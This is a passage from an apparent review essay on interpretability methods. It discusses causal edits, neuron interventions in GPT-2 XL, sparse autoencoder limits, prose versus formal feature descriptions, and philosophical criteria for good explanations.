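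A successful edit does not prove that the model normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample, in which the edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer by a route that the model had not used before. Conversely, removing a feature that the model uses may have no effect if another part does the same job.

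### Whether the vocabulary is large enough

Some researchers think that networks work by combining many simple local rules, each a lookup or a small logical test. OthelloGPT's neurons are a good example. If language models are similar, formal languages already have what is needed to describe them. But any computation can be broken into small rules if the list can be arbitrarily long, so this view is informative only if the rules are few enough to read. Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated mechanisms, which biases the published examples toward them.

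Other evidence suggests that computation is spread over many components, so even a perfect rule for one neuron would describe only part of it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about 2000. If the neuron encoded the year, the model should have answered 2001. They never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer this way. On most tasks, changing a group of neurons chosen by label worked about as well as changing a random group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. In middle and later layers, they saw effects only when they changed several consecutive layers together.

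SAE features are meant to solve this problem by gathering a spread-out concept into one direction. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that this always works. Training with a penalty on the sum of activations shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a signal of strength 1 in one direction keeps 0.8, but a signal with the same total strength spread evenly over 100 directions has only 0.1 in each and disappears. If reasoning consists of a recurring word such as "wait" plus a varied pattern over many directions, the features will keep the word and lose most of the pattern. The model is idealised and covers one kind of SAE in detail, with a similar result for TopK. If it is right, short rules will fit many features well partly because the SAE has already discarded what short rules cannot express.

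### The defence of prose

English has no fixed list of concepts, so an explainer can write "vertical rails" even if nobody has marked them in the images. Huang and colleagues favour formal languages, but they accept that prose is intuitive and expressive and that people can draw conclusions from it without special notation. They attribute its expressiveness to its vagueness, because speakers can describe a complicated world with few words by adjusting the meanings to the context. Someone reading a stored label can't ask what was meant, as they could in a conversation, although an agent that runs new experiments could now answer some of their questions.

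A sentence can also state a purpose. "Marks the end of a sentence so that the next word gets a capital" describes both a neuron's trigger and its effect, while a trie records only the trigger. Explainers don't yet use this advantage well. In the table above, the best labels beat the default ones by 16 points on inputs but only 8 on outputs. A claim about purpose needs an intervention to support it.

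Natural language autoencoders are meant to provide a strict test for descriptions in free prose. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one language model turns an internal vector into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The text can use any concepts, and it is a good description if the reconstruction is accurate. The method has produced readable and informative text for three Claude models. However, the texts contain false claims about what the model was reading, and more training does not make these claims less frequent. The texts also describe the model's state at one moment, whereas a description of a component must hold across inputs.

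How much precision matters depends on how the description will be used. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a patient who will act on an explanation, and for whom false positives are harmful, with a scientist who can weed them out and would rather not miss anything. Someone searching thousands of features for a few worth studying is like the scientist, and a loose sentence may serve them better than an exact rule with low recall. Someone who will edit or switch off a feature based on its description is more like the patient, so precision matters more.

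### What else an explanation needs

*Evaluating Explanations* draws criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science, and accuracy is only one of them. It treats three others as the most important for choosing between explanations. A simple explanation takes little information to state. A fruitful one predicts observations that were not available when someone wrote it. An explanation is hard to vary if changing any part makes it worse, which the paper defines as a local maximum of

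log P(data | explanation) − complexity

Rule B in the "Inc" example is not hard to vary, because dropping its condition about capital letters makes it simpler without making it less accurate on the sample. The criterion therefore favours rule A before anyone has written a test sentence. It would favour rule A even if the feature did require a capital letter, so it can suggest which rule to try first but cannot replace the test.

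Explanations should also unify observations, accounting for several together better than for each one separately. Descriptions of single components do this badly in any format. The paper compares cataloguing all of a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. An account of induction heads does better, because the same mechanism helps with many tasks.

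The paper's limiting case is a complete trace of the network's calculation on a given input. The trace is accurate, falsifiable, causal and unambiguous, and it is a formal proof that the network gives that output. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. It is also more precise than necessary, since small changes to single weights typically leave the network's performance the same. The 16-million-line program that decompilation produced before pruning has much the same fault.
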